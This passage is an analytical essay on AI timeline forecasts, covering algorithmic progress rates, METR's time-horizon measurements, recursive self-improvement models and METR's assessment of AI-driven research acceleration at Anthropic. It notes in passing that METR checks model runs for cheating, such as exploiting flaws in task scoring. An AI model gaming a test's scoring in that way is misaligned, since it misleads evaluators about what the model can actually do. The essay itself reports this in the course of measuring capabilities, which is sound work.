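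Cotra's source misled her because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. Astral Codex Ten explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the easy improvements, and hard tasks, where many remain. Training a frontier model is a hard task. No reading of the evidence Cotra cited would have given 3x, because the fastest figure in it was about 1.9x.

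Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's forecast as having correct premises but a conclusion about twenty years too late. The judgment about the premises is based on data, while the judgment about the conclusion comes from comparing Cotra's median with newer forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong. The accurate forecasts of spending and hardware prices are good evidence that forecasters can predict compounding inputs five years ahead. They are much weaker evidence for the 10³⁵ FLOP requirement, which no one has been able to test.

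### How many years faster algorithms would save

To illustrate the effect of the algorithmic error, suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. Nobody has shown that any particular milestone needs that much. At Epoch's rates, effective compute grows 10.7x a year and would increase about a millionfold in 5.8 years, so the milestone would be roughly as far beyond the models of 2026 as those are beyond GPT-3.

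With a physical growth factor of c a year and an algorithmic growth factor of a, the wait is

years = ln(1,000,000) / (ln(c) + ln(a))

The numerator is 13.8. When physical compute grows 3.6x a year, ln(c) is 1.28. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year adds 1.10, which brings the denominator to 2.38 and the result to 5.8 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. In the last column, physical compute grows only 1.5x a year, about what cheaper chips would provide if spending stopped rising.

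| Algorithmic progress per year | Years if physical compute grows 3.6x | Years if physical compute grows 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 34.1 |
| 1.3x | 9.0 | 20.7 |
| 3x | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 6x | 4.5 | 6.3 |

With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, correcting the algorithmic rate from 1.3x to 3x brings the milestone forward by about three years. Doubling that rate to 6x brings it forward by only another 1.3 years, and doubling it again to 12x by a further 0.8. Each doubling adds 0.69 to the denominator, which makes less difference as the denominator grows. A forecaster who already expects fast progress therefore gains little from settling whether algorithms improve 6x or 12x a year.

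The benefit is larger when physical compute grows more slowly. At 1.5x a year, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year saves 11.5 years instead of three. This is probably part of why the algorithmic error mattered so much in Bio Anchors. Developers cannot keep multiplying their spending until the 2050s, so a forecast with a median that late includes many years of slower hardware growth. For Cotra's 12 orders of magnitude, the correction saves about 6 years if physical compute grows 3.6x a year throughout, and about 23 years if it grows 1.5x.

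A slowdown in hardware can also cancel all the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.5x, the milestone takes 9.2 years, slightly longer than the 9.0 years it takes with algorithms at 1.3x and hardware at 3.6x. Even 9.2 years may be too optimistic, since slower hardware growth could also reduce measured algorithmic progress. In the extreme case, algorithmic progress would fall back to 1.3x and the milestone would take 20.7 years.

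All these savings also depend on the threshold. At 3.6x and 3x, each additional order of magnitude adds just under a year. Raising the requirement from a million to a billion therefore delays the milestone by 2.9 years, which cancels nearly all of the saving from the corrected algorithmic rate. The saving grows in proportion to the logarithm of the requirement. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x saves about 1.6 years on a thousandfold requirement and 6.3 years on a requirement of 10¹².

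Estimates of real thresholds differ by more than this. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all human jobs than one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Astral Codex Ten reports that his estimate ranged from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude, with the most weight around 4. If effective compute grows 10.8x a year, the low end takes about one year and the high end almost nine. More precise growth rates would not narrow that range much.

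### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what models can do in units of human working time, which avoids the need to guess a requirement in FLOP. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure.

The measurement starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

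Each model then attempts every task several times with software that lets it use tools. METR currently makes six runs per task. It checks them for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and corrects the scores where necessary. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

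P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

where P is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%. If b is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. METR finds very similar trends for the two.

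The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on average at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR put the horizon of GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. An employee who knows the code might need far less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a day of that employee's work.

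### The series from 2023 to 2026

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The table gives METR's values on that set.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
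| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth, and the last two rows include the correction. The final value is a lower bound, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew roughly 200-fold in just under three years, which is clearly not a straight line in hours. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line", meaning straight on a logarithmic scale. In METR's original data, which covered models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

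METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowing. That is a reasonable default, but an S-curve can look exponential early on, so the data cannot rule out a ceiling. METR's comparison of curves also ended before most of the fast growth in the table, so it does not show that a single exponential fits the whole period.

### Why the doubling times differ

Published doubling times for the same series range from about seven months to about three. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives seven months for 2019 to 2025, with a possible speedup in 2024. Using Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The Indian Express gave three to four months in April 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the chart before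 METR's latest update. A doubling time of seven months is equivalent to yearly growth of about 3.3x, four months to 8x, and 89 days to about 17x.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. The horizon in the table doubled about every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 3.4 months over the next year, to Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because each uses only two end points. Anyone who starts the trend in 2019 averages the slower early years with the recent ones. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern in the older data, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025 up to August, when he wrote.

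Greenblatt also shows how uncertain a short window is. He had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set then in use, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

METR says the trend is also "somewhat sensitive to task composition". GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one, an increase of more than half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose only from about 50 minutes to an hour. When newer models gain more than older ones from a change of tasks, the trend becomes steeper even though the models are the same. METR did not retest the models from before 2023 on the new set, so the seven-month doubling time on the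 old tasks and the 89-day one on the new tasks are not directly comparable.

The measurement is least certain for long tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, so the true horizon could have been above 12 hours.

Errors in the human task times may do less harm to the doubling time than to the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in those times to METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would have this effect, because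 it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The result doesn't cover a change of tasks, or the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the slope.

Unequal steps in difficulty could also distort the slope. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found runs from about 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. Models crossed it sometime between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in that period may look faster than it was. But the fastest doubling came afterwards, on tasks where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The easy stretch therefore can't explain the recent speed-up, and correcting for it might make the speed-up look larger.

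A more likely explanation is a change in how developers train models. In 2024 they began making heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can on METR's tasks. Developers could increase it very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but once that share is large, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. If this change shortened the doubling time to 89 days, growth should slow again without any change in the longer trend. The explanation is plausible, but the horizon data alone cannot confirm it.

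### What the choice of doubling time does to a date

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, its successors would need 3.4 doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7 to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Years to a one-month horizon | Years to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 89 days | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of four months changes the forecast by well under a year. Moving from seven months to four saves nearly two years on the longer target. As with effective compute, the savings shrink as the rate rises and grow with the distance to the threshold. The dates in the table are for a 50% success rate. If a milestone requires 80%, the starting point is lower and every date moves later. By the first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the difference between 80% and 50% is almost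 four doublings, which adds more than two years at seven months per doubling and just under one year at 89 days.

Forecasters can extend the trends in effective compute and task length separately, but converting one into the other is less reliable because they don't yet have a stable rule for it. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year while task length doubled every seven months, each hundredfold increase in effective compute went with a tenfold increase in task length. The illustrative millionfold increase in effective compute would then increase task length about a thousandfold. If task length doubled every four months instead, the same increase in compute would raise it more than 100,000-fold.

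In November 2026, METR replaced its chart with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The evidence for the steady trend is strongest on tasks that a computer can check, and progress on ordinary work may be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at about 16 minutes.

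Evidence that progress has sped up also challenges the assumption of a constant rate. METR reviewed internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8 and that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

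## The case for acceleration

A forecaster who extends a steady doubling time assumes that each doubling will take as long as the last. The main argument against this assumption is that AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. If better systems speed up that research, each doubling will take less time than the last, and even compounding forecasts will underestimate progress.

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than the evidence for it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". People in the field now usually talk about recursive self-improvement, which strictly means AI that designs its own successor without human involvement. Weaker versions, in which AI only makes human researchers faster, could also make progress accelerate.

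Progress speeds up only if AI adds research capacity faster than research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

### The returns parameter r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more computer hardware, and they frame this as a question with a numerical answer. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Progress can then come only from software, which they define to include model designs, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. If progress still kept speeding up, the acceleration would not depend on building new chip factories.

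The answer depends on r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far. As a formula,

S = E^r

where S is software efficiency and E is cumulative effort, both relative to a starting point. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency twice, which is a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, total effort has to grow fourfold to double efficiency once.

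To double S, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also enlarges the workforce. When AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in the workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

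When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so growth slows but never stops.

The table shows how long ten doublings take, a gain of about a thousandfold, if the first one takes 4 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
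|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months |
| 1.18 | 10% shorter | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.88 | 10% longer | 64 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 341 years |

The tenth doubling takes about a month and a half if r is 1.18 and more than nine months if r is 0.88. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, the curve would become infinite after 40 months, which is how long ten doublings take under steady growth.

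Gradual acceleration makes little difference to when a nearby milestone is reached. At a constant four months per doubling, three doublings take 12 months. They take 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 13.2 months if each is 10% longer. Acceleration is also hard to detect early, because ordinary noise in the data could hide a gap of a month or so.

### Whether r is above 1

A forecaster can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, then

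r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency growth using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. For example, OpenAI found that image recognition needed 18 times less computing power to run in 2017 than in 2012, a doubling in efficiency about every 15 months. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first systems that can fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better successors within months, even on fixed hardware.

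The answer depends on what counts as effort. If software efficiency triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates for training, and the number of researchers doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6, and the ten doublings take 16 months. But researchers also need computers to run experiments. If experiments limit progress, and the compute for them grows fivefold a year like the compute in the largest training runs, r is 1.10/1.61, or about 0.7, and the same ten doublings take 21 years. The growth rates for researchers and experiments are illustrative, but a forecaster can get either answer from the same record of software progress. The true value of r is probably between the two, since progress needs both researchers and experiments, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

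The estimate of r also falls if some of the measured software gain came from buying more compute, because that part would disappear once hardware stopped growing. With efficiency growing only 1.3x a year and the number of researchers doubling, r is about 0.4.

Eth and Davidson expect two problems to slow progress without necessarily preventing acceleration: computing power for experiments is short, and training each new generation of AI can take months. They argue that more efficient algorithms ease both problems, because they reduce the computing power that experiments need and shorten training runs. This seems right unless researchers can find the next improvement only by testing ideas at ever larger scales.

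An r below 1 would not rule out a period of very fast progress. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can automate research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This larger workforce would speed up progress immediately. The speedup would fade with r below 1, but AI might pass several milestones first.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

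Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so direct evidence can only come from companies where AI does part of the work. The most detailed comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent those 11 weeks at Anthropic.

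METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would prevent more. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared. The material included test scores for unreleased models, records of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

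METR took its 1.9x estimate from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

METR's other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including all developers gave 1.4x. An estimate of 1.1x would mean almost no acceleration. There is therefore fairly good evidence of some speed-up at Anthropic but much weaker evidence that the pace has doubled, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure to the whole industry.

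Naam explains Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points on its index go with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, close to the published estimates of four months. At 1.9 times that pace, it would double about every 2.3 months. The 2.3-month figure is only a rough guide, because scores on Anthropic's index may not convert to task lengths in the same way.

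Much of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic had already reported a 1.7x speed-up in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. They make it less plausible, but a few points at the end of a series strongly influence its slope, and outsiders cannot check the models' scores.

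METR gave three reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI in Anthropic's research progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9x to about 1.6x. METR also thought it might have underestimated the acceleration, because AI could take over more research tasks and speed up progress further.

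The result matters to Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not think its models had reached this point, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

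METR's assessment is more recent and uses data up to late October, so it does not by itself prove the earlier statements wrong. But METR also reviewed public and private versions of the August report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the line.

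Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was more cautious. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

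### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace supports the feedback argument only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but its compute had already been growing in the earlier period, and that growth had not sped up enough to explain the faster pace.

METR also considered causes other than AI. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, a large new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress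 about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains do not add up to a company-wide speed-up. For example, if AI makes half of a job 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. Staff could be right about the work they do with AI even if the company speeds up far less.

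Surveys outside the company show the same gap between speed and value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI had made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (both medians). Participants estimated the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think that even the value estimates were too high.

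Kwa (2026), writing for METR, based his estimate on code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa used standard economic models to estimate what this implied for a researcher's total output. With every model, the increase from coding agents alone was above 2x. These estimates depend on new code being as valuable and concise, line for line, as old code, which is doubtful when AI can write code with almost no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace of progress if experiments were the bottleneck.

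METR's result was higher than several well-informed people had expected. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had concluded earlier in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR had already raised the possibility of a larger effect in May, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) criticized the company for, among other things, overlooking how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it.

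The public has to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. McCandlish said this information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who complained that the published version "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

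Critics also question METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this kind of work. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, though they do give it access and free use of their models. METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, which is evidence that it did not go easy on the company. But it could still have misread incomplete data, and it admitted that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret what they had. The 1.9x figure comes from a measurement that METR could describe in public, whereas the 80% figure is mostly a judgement that outsiders cannot test.

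### What a faster pace does to the date

If the pace has doubled and stays doubled, the wait for any milestone halves. But METR's estimate covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the pace will hold, keep rising or fall back. The table shows how much this matters for milestones that would have taken 4 and 10 years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | 4 years of old progress | 10 years of old progress |
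|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 4 years | 10 years |
| Doubles for one year, then falls back | 3 years | 9 years |
| Stays at 1.3x | 3.1 years | 7.7 years |
| Stays at 2x | 2 years | 5 years |
| Stays at 3x | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every year | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |

The nearer milestone arrives at the same time whether the pace holds at 3x or starts at 2x and keeps doubling. For the more distant one, these two cases differ by more than a year, and a pace that falls back shortens the ten-year wait by only one year. METR's uncertainty about today's pace therefore matters most for near milestones, while the timing of distant ones depends mainly on whether the acceleration continues.

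The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, made one of the largest forecast revisions after METR's report. Its new forecasts cover two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all of the group's forecasters now think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. If METR is right, they say, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027.

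Eli Lifland, one of these forecasters, moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A doubled pace alone does not explain so large a change. In November 2026, mid-2030 was a little over three and a half years away, and halving that wait gives autumn 2028. Lifland must therefore also expect the pace to keep rising, or have changed his mind about how much progress the milestone needs. The group named METR's report as its biggest single source among many influences.

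Assumptions about acceleration had moved the group's forecasts before. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups before AI could do all the work. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August update brought its dates only slightly closer, and the revision by several years came in November. These forecasts are for different milestones, so the changes can't simply be added together, but they show how far a forecast can move within a year when it depends on a speed-up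 that nobody has measured well.

Mowshowitz also expects very fast progress, though he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. He also notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the forecast date, as in the last column of the table.

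AI Futures assumes in all of its dates that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That assumption may not hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay sets out what he wants from legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up its own development without causing runaway growth. Let k be the number of times research effort doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Under full automation on fixed hardware, k is 1. While people still do part of the research, k is probably smaller. Growth accelerates on its own only if r × k is above 1.

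Below that point, AI amplifies growth that depends on other inputs, such as new staff and more computers. If those inputs keep growing at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at

1 / (1 − r × k)

times the rate it would have without AI's help. With r × k at 0.5, for example, progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that pace.

In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop was far too weak to run away. He estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. If strength means r × k, his estimate puts it at about 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11–25% faster in the long run.

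METR's central figures suggest a stronger loop than this. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and growth settles at that rate, r × k is about 0.4. The loop would still need to be about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. This comparison is rough because one year is too short for growth to settle, and a company that has just adopted much better tools may get a temporary boost that would look like a strong loop in this formula. METR also measured progress in test scores rather than software efficiency.

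Naam's case rests partly on how AI performs in real research. In OpenAI's internal data, its models completed research tasks without human help only 86% of the time, even when the tasks would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Fully automated research would require completing many such tasks in sequence. If failures were independent and nothing corrected them, a chain of ten tasks would succeed only about 22% of the time. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them autonomously. His later data on task lengths at OpenAI also support his case.

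One reply is that Naam is measuring the loop before automation has had its main effect. If r is 1.2 and k is 0.15, r × k is 0.18, which is within his range. Full automation would raise k to 1 and r × k to 1.2, so growth would start to accelerate even if r, the returns to research, stayed the same. Under these assumptions, the loop's weakness today is not evidence that it will stay weak.

Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point and to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the results, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. But he doubts that automation would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he thinks diminishing returns will continue to apply once people are no longer involved. The dispute is therefore about r, which Eth and Davidson think is probably above 1. Their estimate depends on counting researchers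 rather than experiments, and Naam's caution is reasonable as long as nobody knows which of the two limits progress more.

METR's work inside Anthropic could have helped settle this, because it looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. METR saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. The finding also doesn't establish that progress will accelerate, since progress can continue for a year at a steady rate.

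This dispute affects the dates of milestones a few years away less than it might seem. A milestone that would take 4 years without help from AI would take 3.2 to 3.6 years if AI makes progress 11–25% faster, as Naam's estimate implies. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it would take 2.4 years, even if the loop never becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

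## The case for a slowdown

Nothing can grow by a fixed percentage forever, so AI progress will slow at some point even if AI takes over the research. Forecasters with long timelines expect the slowdown to come before AI reaches the most important milestones. Some think they can already see it in METR's data, while others infer it from the chips and money that further progress would need.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

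An S-curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r, which reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling on date m, follows the formula

x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Early on, an S-curve closely follows the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Dividing the S-curve's value x by this exponential gives 1 − x/K, so the curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential, and its growth rate, r × (1 − x/K), is still 90% of the early rate.

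METR's measurements are far too imprecise to reveal a 10% gap in any one model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, and an S-curve doesn't fall below its exponential by that factor until it has reached 57% of its ceiling. Combining data from many models averages out some of the noise. But forecasters fit their exponential to the same data, so a slowdown also flattens the fitted line, which makes the shortfall look smaller.

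Growth on a logistic curve can slow quickly. Rising from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about 3.2 early doubling times (ln(9)/ln(2)), and it takes as long again to reach nine tenths. With an early doubling time of four months, a curve could go from looking exponential to being nearly flat in a little over two years.

A ceiling also has to be low enough to matter. In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Hartmann (2023) expected AI to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knew everything humans know. He thought limits on compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world would stop it there. Thomas Larsen replied that he also expected an S-curve, but one that flattened far above human level. He argued that better algorithms must be possible because people learn from much less data than language models do. They disagreed about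 K, the height of the ceiling, which forecasters cannot estimate from early data.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, by release date. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

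An inflection point in June 2025 is a strong claim, because an S-curve can at most double after its inflection point. The leading models of that spring and summer had time horizons between about 1.5 hours (OpenAI's o3) and 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5), so the fitted curve must level off at very roughly 3 to 4.5 hours.

The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. However, Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models almost all the weight, since a 10% error on GPT-5 is 14 minutes, while GPT-4's whole horizon is only a few minutes. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair. They also tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it, as METR did with its exponential.

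They had a second model, which gives a reason for the slowdown. It splits ability into what a base model can do and what reasoning adds, where reasoning means training a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced this kind of training with o1 in 2024. The model is

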